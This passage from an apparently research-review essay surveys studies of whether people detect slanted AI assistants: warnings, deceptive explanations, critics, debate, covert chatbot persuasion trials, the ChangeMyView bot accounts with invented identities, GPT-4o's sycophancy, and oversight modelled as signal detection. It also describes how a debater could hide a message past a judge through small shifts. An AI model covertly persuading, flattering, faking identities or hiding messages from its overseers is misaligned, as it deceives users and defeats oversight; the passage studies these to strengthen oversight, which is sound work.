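The percentages come from different assistants and topics, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. The results do suggest that making a warning specific is not enough to make it work. Röttger and colleagues' disclaimers named particular distortions and had no clear effect, while Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked, perhaps because it raised the possibility of a motive. If people know that an assistant may be trying to change their minds, they have a reason to look for the other side of the argument, which they don't get from learning that AI tends to exaggerate. The icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment fits this explanation, because it warned of possible errors rather than a motive and did not lower trust by itself.

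The task could also explain the difference. The warnings that failed, in studies by Röttger and colleagues and by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, were about writing tools, whereas the forewarnings that worked were about conversations. A person who has read a warning can dispute each point in a conversation, but someone who accepts a suggestion while writing makes it part of their own argument and may find it harder to discount. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving Orchinik and Rand's warning to people who use a biased autocomplete.

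A general warning looks the same on sound and slanted answers, so it can help readers tell them apart only by getting them to read more closely. A specific flag can identify slanted answers for readers, but their accuracy then depends on the flag's accuracy.

### Better discrimination or blanket distrust

A warning that helps people tell slanted answers from sound ones should make them more suspicious of only the slanted ones, while a warning that causes blanket distrust should make them more suspicious of both. To distinguish these effects, researchers would need at least four groups: slanted and honest assistants, each with and without the warning. They would also need to check whether people still act on good advice from the honest assistant. In trials of live flags, some of the honest assistant's answers should carry false flags, at the rate expected of a real detector.

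Even with this design, researchers often use an analysis that can mislead: they compare the average ratings of good and bad items and treat a wider gap as better judgement. Higham, of the University of Southampton, warns that this gap also depends on where people set their thresholds. For the hypothetical reader whose d′ stayed at about 0.5 after a warning, the gap between hits and false alarms still grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. Higham recommends measures from signal detection theory, such as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen slanted answer arouses more suspicion than a randomly chosen sound one.

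Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, did include both kinds of text, though they studied false claims instead of slant. They showed 433 people in China eight health posts written by GPT-4, half of them accurate, and randomly added a red label to some identifying them as AI-generated. The label made the accurate posts less credible and the false ones more credible, so it neither helped readers tell them apart nor made readers distrust all the posts. An experiment with only false posts would have found only that the label increased belief. Eight posts are too few to generalize from, and Lin and Zhang suggest that favourable attitudes toward AI in China may have contributed to the result.

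Training may improve people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable content more than a label does. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of everything. But other re-analyses of this kind of training found that people called more items false and were no better at telling them apart. These findings also concern news, where unreliable items often have recognisable features that a slanted AI answer may lack.

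### Warning fatigue

Earlier research on computer security warnings found that people stop paying attention to warnings they see constantly. Participants in Smith and colleagues' preliminary interviews expected repeated interruptions to become a burden, so the final interface interrupted users only once and let them choose whether to open the rest of the information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their statement of intent may lose its effect as users get used to it. Neither experiment tested whether repetition weakens a warning, because both measured a warning's effect within a single session.

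Users probably tire of warnings fastest when the warnings tell them little. A disclaimer under every answer gives them no reason to read one answer more carefully than the next, and they learn to dismiss flags from a detector that is usually wrong. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more manipulation. A useful trial would show people mostly honest answers and an occasional slanted one over several weeks, and measure whether they still open the explanation when a flag is right.

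## Explanations, critiques and debate as aids to the reader

A warning can make readers suspicious of an answer, but it rarely gives them anything new to judge it by. Some aids instead add arguments about the question itself, unlike DISARM's explanations, which described persuasion tactics. The assistant can explain its reasoning, a second model can criticise the answer, or two models can argue opposite sides while the reader decides. Language models also write this extra text, so it may be wrong or slanted too.

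### The assistant's own explanation

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether an explanation makes a wrong verdict more convincing. 589 Americans made 11,780 ratings of news headlines on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system told them, sometimes wrongly, whether the headline was true, and they could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3.

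The researchers estimated that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered it in the true ones by a further 0.72. The explanation therefore added a little under half the effect of the verdict alone.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional, as fake news often is. Honest explanations may also have had less effect because they mostly confirmed what people already thought. The result does not show that a false explanation is more persuasive than an honest one when both contradict what the reader believes.

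The researchers also compared logically valid and invalid explanations. An explanation is valid if its being true would guarantee that the verdict is correct. If a false headline claims that a city has banned bicycles, "The council outlawed bicycles in March" would be a valid, though invented, explanation for calling it true. "The city has many bicycle accidents" would be invalid, because a city can have accidents without a ban. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones, but validity made no clear difference for true headlines.

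Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could protect them. It would probably help less with slanted answers. It doesn't follow logically from the one-sided boiler answer that a boiler is the better choice, but a reader can see this only by thinking of the running costs that the answer left out.

People who said they knew more about a headline's subject were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the reason. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the explanation, so a convincing one may have made them feel better informed.

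### Verdicts, evidence and both sides

An honest assistant can also mislead people when it justifies a wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which people write statements meant to fool others. Each participant had one of five kinds of help, and ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) wrote any explanations they saw.

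| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Participants who read the explanation did about as well overall as those who read the passages (74% and 73%), and took 1.0 minute per claim rather than 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than guessing. Adding the passages did not clearly fix this, although participants took the time to read them.

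Seeing both sides protected people from wrong explanations but cost them some of the benefit of right ones. Which effect matters more depends on how often the model is right. If it is right with probability *p*, readers judge this share of claims correctly:

- with one explanation: 0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*)
- with both sides: 0.73*p* + 0.56(1 − *p*)

The two are equal when *p* is 0.6. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so the single explanation did better on average. Newer models are right more often, which favours a single explanation further if their errors are accidental. But an assistant with a hidden goal will mislead people on the questions that affect that goal, and its accuracy on other questions will make them trust it more.

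The model's mistakes partly protected participants in this experiment. When participants rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false while listing facts that supported it. When participants saw both sides, the two explanations sometimes reached the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue its assigned side. A more capable model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

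Researchers have since looked for aids that people follow less blindly. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides these into methods that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and methods that help them understand how reliable the system is. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which raters checked the factual accuracy of sentences, provides some support for the first approach. On sentences the model got wrong, raters who saw its verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters, while those who saw the evidence without the verdict did not. This fits Danry and colleagues' finding that a bare verdict has a large effect.

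Explanations can also affect trust in the system as a whole. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw a model's explanation accepted more of the AI's answers and trusted the AI more than people who had only the source document. But they did not trust the explanation itself any more than the document. Asking people whether they trust an explanation may therefore miss some of its influence.

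### Critiques from a second model

A second model can check an assistant's answer for faults that the assistant has no incentive to mention. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for model-written code. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that critics can also raise problems that do not exist.

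An invented flaw does less harm when the reader can check it. A programmer who reads that some code fails on negative numbers can run it on one, and loses only a minute if the critic was wrong. A reader who cannot check a criticism must either trust it, and so reject some sound answers, or ignore it and get no help.

Better models may not make this easier. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques, but also gave answers that were harder to criticise. These trends work against each other, so the reader benefits only if criticism improves faster.

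Elasky and colleagues tested critiques on AI judges. One model answered programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. The first model defended its answer, and in some trials a critic also agreed or disagreed with it. In three of the five combinations of models, adding the critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as it did without the critic. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit.

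In the other two combinations, the critic had no clear effect. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the answers much less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but human readers might also treat a critique as a substitute for checking, especially if it sounds thorough.

### Debate and consultancy

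In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They argued that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side should have an advantage.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Consultancy is closer than debate to ordinary use of an assistant with a hidden goal, because the reader sees only one side and does not know who chose it.

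Much of the early evidence for debate comes from questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy in this setting. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, including people, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But according to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the text too, so much of the benefit may come from debaters pointing judges to the right passage.

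That benefit would still help people who consult an assistant, since they often lack the evidence. But debaters in experiments of this kind have also been able to use verified quotations, whereas an ordinary reader has to check whether the quotations in a chatbot's answer are genuine.

### Human judges in the 2026 experiment

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Participants chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debates had three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. A separate group talked to a single consultant, which argued for one of the statements.

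| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence before and after (0 to 100) | 58, 68 | 57, 73 |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% overstates how well people judged the debates. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some improvement would have occurred even if everyone had guessed again. The group's final score was 53 out of 92, and guessing would produce a score at least that high about 9% of the time.

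The changes in people's answers are better evidence. After the debate, about 35% of the people who were wrong at first switched to the right answer, while only 11% of those who were right switched to the wrong one. After consultancy, the two rates were about equal (41% and 44%). Consultancy also left people more confident.

The comparison is imperfect because people in the consultancy group could question the model, while the debate group read a finished transcript. This makes the consultancy result more discouraging, since the chance to ask questions did not protect people, perhaps because they did not know what to ask.

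Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned from a debate to another question on the same topic. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, for instance, the researchers might ask about an accident in 2000. Of the 89 people in this group, 50.6% answered the first question correctly before the debate, and 58.4% answered the related question correctly afterwards. The improvement was not statistically significant, and the two questions may have differed in difficulty. The researchers point out that the final score was close to the other debate group's, but with so few people the true difference could be as large as 15 percentage points.

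Combining several people's judgements gave better results. The researchers grouped 216 participants in threes, each group having read the same debate, and took the majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. In a separate test, discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy any further.

AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could add little. When the researchers told them to start from either a correct or an incorrect belief, two of the five improved significantly. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping about AI judges.

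The result for human judges may not generalise either. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, debate did not help raters when the model was right or hurt them when it was wrong, and the researchers suspect that raters ignored it. People who check one sentence after another may be less willing to read two arguments than people who see a single debate on an unfamiliar subject.

### Misleading people with true facts

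A debate can expose a false statement, but a debater may be able to persuade readers without making one. In Costello and colleagues' research, belief in conspiracy theories still rose somewhat when the model was told to use only accurate claims.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a debate can reach the right outcome and still influence the judge in hidden ways. In a hypothetical debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, one debater correctly argues that it is, but picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict but also absorbs the suggestion about maintenance, which nobody was debating.

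They prove a version of this for a formal kind of debate. One debater reports a series of probabilities, and an opponent can challenge any report that is too inaccurate. Since each report only has to be roughly right, the debater can shift every one by a small amount Δ, upward to signal one message and downward to signal another. No shift is large enough to lose a challenge, so the debater wins about as often as before. Over *T* rounds, the information about the message grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* before levelling off, so many small shifts together can reveal a message that one shift would not.

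Holland and colleagues also propose a partial defence, in which the opponent can challenge the average error over the last *W* reports. Honest errors partly cancel out because they go in both directions, so a constant lean remains visible in the average. The smallest detectable lean is proportional to 1/√*W*, so a check on 100 reports can detect a lean one-tenth the size of the smallest one detectable from a single report. However, the judge has to do more work and needs a reliable source of correct values to compare the reports with.

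The proof concerns how much information a debate can carry, not whether the judge ends up believing anything false. Extending the bridge example shows how that could happen. Suppose the damage came either from neglect or from a collision with a barge, and that the two seem equally likely at first. Three facts are true. To keep the calculation simple, treat them as independent pieces of evidence and give each a hypothetical weight:

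| Fact | How likely the fact is if neglect was the cause, relative to the collision | Probability of neglect after this fact and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| The council skipped the last two inspections | 2 times as likely | 67% |
| The cracked joints are rusty | 2 times as likely | 80% |
| Photographs from the day before the collision show no cracks | 1/12 as likely | 25% |

The odds that neglect was to blame start at 1 to 1. The first two facts raise them to 4 to 1, and the third lowers them to 1 to 3. A reader who hears only the first two facts, both true, and weighs them correctly will be 80% sure that neglect was to blame. All three facts together support only 25%.

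If the debate is about what caused the damage, an opponent who knows about the photographs has good reason to mention them, and the reader can reach 25%. But if the debate is about whether the bridge is safe, the opponent has to argue that it is, and mentioning a collision that cracked it would hurt that case. Neither debater brings up the photographs, and the reader correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe but wrongly blames the council.

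The opponent also cannot correct the omission without knowing about the photographs, and may not try if both debaters have the same slant. That is a particular risk when they are copies of one model, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Even if the reader learns the third fact, they have to recognise how much it matters. Someone who just counts the facts on each side will still blame the council, because two facts count against it and one counts in its favour.

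### What each aid leaves to the reader

| Aid | What it gives the reader | What the reader must still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's explanation | Reasons to examine | Spot false claims, weak logic and omissions |
| Source passages | Evidence without a verdict | Read the passages, decide what they show and notice if something is missing |
| A second model's critique | Possible errors and omissions | Check whether each one is real and important |
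| A consultant who answers questions | A chance to ask for more | Think of the right questions and judge the replies |
| Debate | A case for each side | Weigh the two cases and notice what neither side mentions |

Source passages depend least on a model's judgement, but something still has to select them. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and people did much worse on the other claims.

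A critique aimed at omissions looks like the best fit for slanted answers. Once a critic has mentioned running costs, for example, a reader of the boiler answer can easily look them up. A debate would probably cover them too, but it would take longer to read, and the debater arguing for heat pumps might leave out the drawbacks that the first answer got right. This is a guess, because the human experiments on explanations and debate used questions with a right answer, and none tested an answer that was slanted but entirely true.

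As with live flags, the critic would have to come from somebody other than the business that gave the assistant its hidden goal.

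## Field experiments and deployed chatbots

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to read what an assistant wrote. Ordinary users decide for themselves what to ask about and when to stop reading, so a slanted assistant may get few chances to influence them. But they may also use it for months, which gives them more time both to notice a slant and to be influenced by it. Evidence from ordinary use is scarce, though it now includes one large experiment.

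### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that stealthily argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

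Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a two-choice question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The group with the unmodified chatbot makes this a stronger test than many of the laboratory studies, because it shows how far attitudes drift when nobody is trying to change them. The effect of the open conversation was about what laboratory results would lead us to expect. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations is about 11 points, and an effect of 0.034 is about one point.

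The stealth effect may have been zero. If the three groups were equal in size and the analysis didn't adjust for people's initial views, the margin of error would be about 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect could then be as high as 0.12, only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

The abstract does not report how often the policy came up or whether any users noticed the chatbot arguing against them. Many users may never have received any such arguments. Others could have noticed the arguments and resisted them, or read them without recognizing them as arguments and not changed their minds.

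### How persuasive AI is when people have agreed to talk

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the strongest laboratory result in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which analyses 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

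The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves, researched them for about eight hours and competed for a £1,000 prize. Most of them later returned for a second attempt after eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

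| Persuader | Shift in attitude compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | About 13 to 14 points |

None of the 275 people tested in these groups was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

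The AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

A chatbot that slips an argument into a conversation about something else can't usually include 294 words on economic policy without revealing that it is trying to persuade. But brevity cannot explain most of the gap between Kalla's two results. The limited AI still had about 70% of its full effect, while Kalla's stealth chatbot had less than 10% of the effect of the open conversation.

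### Weak arguments or few opportunities

The gap could mean that hidden persuasion is weak, or that it rarely gets an opportunity. Kalla emphasises opportunity, arguing that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, draw on an older theory from political science, in which people must first receive a message and then accept it. In its simplest form:

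average effect = share of people who receive the argument × effect on those who receive it

If Kalla's figure of 0.034 is an average over everyone assigned to the stealth chatbot, it includes any who never mentioned the policy. The effect on those who did receive the arguments depends on how many there were:

| Participants who received the hidden arguments | Average effect on them, in standard deviations |
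|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

If everyone received the arguments, hidden persuasion barely worked, but if only one person in ten received them, it worked nearly as well on those people as the open conversation did on the third group.

Other experiments suggest that hidden persuasion can have a substantial effect once a conversation on the subject has begun. In Smith and colleagues' study, participants who saw no warnings moved about 15 points toward an assistant's hidden goal, though some of that was probably drift. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, telling the chatbot to conceal its persuasion reduced its effect by about 60% but did not eliminate it. If concealment reduced the effect of Kalla's chatbot by the same proportion, the effect on people who received its arguments would have been about 0.14, and about a quarter of participants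 would have received them. This is only an illustration, because choosing a novel is very different from changing one's mind about economic policy.

Timing may also have contributed. The effect of an argument read in the second week had more than a month to fade before the experiment ended, whereas the open conversation came after the period of ordinary use. To separate these explanations, researchers could add a group whose chatbot argues openly whenever the policy comes up, and count how often the chatbot argues in both groups.

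The average effect on the public matters most in an election, and Kalla's experiment is reassuring about that effect whichever explanation is right. It is less reassuring about practical advice, because someone who asks an assistant whether to buy a heat pump has already raised the subject, so an assistant with a reason to favour boilers doesn't have to wait for a chance to persuade them.

### The missing evidence of mass persuasion

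Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuading people in the laboratory has not carried over to politics or social media. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that. They lost heavily, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

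A few campaigns also used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied moved by 13 points, as in the laboratory, the average for all the voters contacted would move by only about 0.2 points.

Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli calls the laboratory setting "easy-mode persuasion", since participants have agreed to pay attention and may not hold their views firmly.

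Simon thinks it is harder to get someone's attention than to persuade them once they are listening. David Rand, who has run large experiments on AI and voting, makes the same point in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably does not extend beyond the lab, but warns that persuasion is much harder to measure than AI's ability in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch counts building relationships and capturing attention as forms of persuasion, but a short conversation about policy does not test either of them.

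The election evidence is weaker than Tadepalli suggests. Advertisements made with AI are not conversations, so their failure is little evidence about chatbots. Election results also have many causes, and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the text messages as a way to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them, so a voter who stopped replying had not necessarily resisted persuasion.

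AI persuasion can be cost-effective even when response rates are low. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 with traditional campaigning.

The more important limitation is that all of Tadepalli's examples involve persuaders looking for an audience, while popular assistants already have one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics. A company that slanted its own assistant would not have to persuade anyone to reply to a text message, but it would still depend on users raising the right subjects, as Kalla's chatbot did.

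### Covert accounts on ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there from November 2024 to March 2025. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed the archive that the moderators released, which contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

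For each discussion, the researchers' system generated 16 possible replies, had a language model choose the best and posted it after a random delay. It tailored some replies to the person's apparent age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had inferred from their earlier posts. In about 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma. About 65% appealed to invented personal experience. In one comment about democracy, the supposed author claimed to "work in tech" and to have met construction workers who could explain social issues better than most political analysts.

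There is little sign that members recognised the accounts as AI while the experiment was running. The researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told members on 26 April. Members and moderators objected, Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the comments changed minds without users knowing. But nobody surveyed members before the disclosure, so the record would not include anyone who suspected a bot and moved on.

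Members almost certainly knew that the replies were trying to change their minds, because that is the purpose of the forum. The researchers concealed who was writing and invented the writers' credentials and experiences. The episode is therefore better evidence about whether people notice AI authorship and false identities than about whether they notice slant.

The experiment is also weak evidence about how persuasive the replies were. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account, so some members said they had changed their minds. But comparing the AI's success rate with that of human commenters would not isolate the effect of AI, because people choose which posts to answer and don't usually write 16 drafts. Members had also invited counterarguments, and some may have awarded a delta for a good point that barely changed their view. The researchers withdrew their preliminary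 paper, and the released archive does not record which version of the system wrote each comment, so nobody can use the archive to test whether personal tailoring helped.

### A flattering update that users liked

The best-documented slant in a deployed assistant was unintended. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained what had gone wrong. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

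One of the changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which had good results, and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, for which OpenAI had no specific test. The company released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called that decision wrong.

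After the release, users shared examples of absurd praise online, and OpenAI concluded within a couple of days that something was wrong. Trial participants had presumably received similar flattery, but they rated whether they liked it rather than whether they thought it was deserved.

Users probably noticed more easily after the release because many of them could compare examples. Extravagant praise for one person's business idea may seem sincere until that person sees the assistant praising other people's ideas too. The change was also sudden, so regular users could remember how the previous version had behaved. If a slant had been there from the start, they would have had no earlier behavior to compare it with, and a slant that consisted of omissions would not stand out in a screenshot.

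Public incidents are a biased sample of the slants in deployed assistants, because nobody reports a slant they have missed. If ten assistants are slanted and users expose two of them, the public record will contain only those two cases. Researchers therefore cannot use such a record to estimate the share of slants that people detect, however many cases it contains.

### How users rate conversations that may harm their judgement

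A company can look for problems in its own records without waiting for complaints. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's value judgements with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

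Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. In some, the assistant enthusiastically confirmed a user's belief that other people were persecuting them. In others, it passed firm moral judgement on a partner or relative after hearing only one side, or wrote an entire personal message that the user apparently sent unchanged.

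Users gave more positive ratings to conversations with greater potential for this kind of harm. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and a user may reasonably like a conversation that an outside observer finds worrying. Even so, the ratings are consistent with the GPT-4o trial and the sycophancy experiments, in which people preferred assistants that took their side.

The pattern partly reversed when a conversation showed signs that the harm had already happened. Users gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have adopted the assistant's value judgements or acted on its advice against their own values. Some presumably came to regret what they had done.

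This method is also limited because most of these conversations involved no hidden goal, and many users had asked for the judgement or message they received. A model searching transcripts for signs of distorted judgement may miss an accurate answer that leaves out half the relevant facts, because the user will probably accept it and change the subject.

Ratings remained favourable and did not fall when users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, so a company relying on ratings would have counted those conversations as successes.

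## What oversight schemes require of human readers

Developers, employers and lawmakers rely on people to catch bad outputs at several points, each of which calls for a somewhat different ability.

| Role | What the person must be able to do | A finding that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating answers for training | Prefer sound answers to slanted ones on average | Wen and colleagues' raters approved 30% to 47% of wrong answers even before RLHF |
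| Approving an answer before use | Catch the individual bad answer | Chanda and colleagues' physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the assistant was wrong |
| Reporting problems as a user | Notice a slant unprompted and think it worth reporting | Only 22.3% of Salvi and colleagues' shoppers reported bias under open persuasion, even when asked |
| Judging a debate | Weigh two cases and notice what neither mentions | Carro and colleagues' judges chose the right answer 57.6% of the time |
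| Overseeing a system as the law requires | Recognise a fault and act on it | Gaudeul and colleagues' professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, despite a warning |

A weak ability to detect slant can be enough for rating answers in training. Training combines thousands of ratings, so even raters who only slightly prefer sound answers will gradually make slant rarer. The same ability can be useless for approving a single answer before a doctor or a customer acts on it, because no other ratings average out the reader's mistakes.

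*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise treats monitoring as a signal detection task. Its preconditions include that the overseer can access the relevant cues in time and can detect them. An answer slanted by omission does not meet the first precondition, because the cue is a fact missing from the screen. The paper also lists poor attention, motivation and training as obstacles to detection.

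### Many sound answers and few slanted ones

The hypothetical reader used earlier to explain d′ flagged 22% of slanted answers and 10% of sound ones. If this reader reviews 10,000 answers, of which 1% are slanted, they will flag 22 of the 100 slanted answers and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only about one in 46 flagged answers will be slanted.

An obvious remedy is to have five people read every answer. If they judge independently, the chance that all five miss a slanted answer is 0.78⁵, or 29%, so at least one of them will catch it 71% of the time. But at least one of them will also flag 41% of the sound answers. The result depends on how many flags it takes to reject an answer:

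| Rule | Slanted answers flagged, of 100 | Sound answers flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 22 | 990 | 2.2% |
| Five readers, at least one flag | 71 | 4,054 | 1.7% |
| Five readers, at least two flags | 30 | 806 | 3.6% |
| Five readers, at least three flags | 7 | 85 | 8.1% |

Requiring two flags catches more slanted answers than relying on a single reader and raises fewer false alarms. However, it costs five times as much and still misses 70% of the slanted answers.

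### Readers who miss the same things

These figures assume that readers miss slanted answers independently of one another, which is unlikely. If an answer about boilers leaves out running costs, everyone who does not know about running costs will miss the omission. Readers who share a political view will also tend to overlook a slant in its favour.

Suppose that readers still catch 22% of slanted answers on average, but only because some of the answers are easy for them and the rest are impossible:

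| Slanted answers that readers can spot at all | Chance that a reader spots one of those | Caught by at least one of 5 readers | Caught by at least one of 20 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22% | 71% | 99% |
| Half | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| A quarter | 88% | 25% | 25% |

In the bottom row, going from one reader to five raises the detection rate by only three percentage points. The four extra readers may still add false alarms, because readers can misjudge sound answers for many unrelated reasons. If their false alarms are independent, 20 readers will together flag 88% of the sound answers.

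A test of one reader can't distinguish these three cases, because the hit rate is 22% in all of them. To find out whether more reviewers would help, an organisation has to give several people the same slanted answers and see whether they miss the same ones. If they do, adding one reviewer with different knowledge or politics would help more than adding several similar ones.

### What a large group can detect

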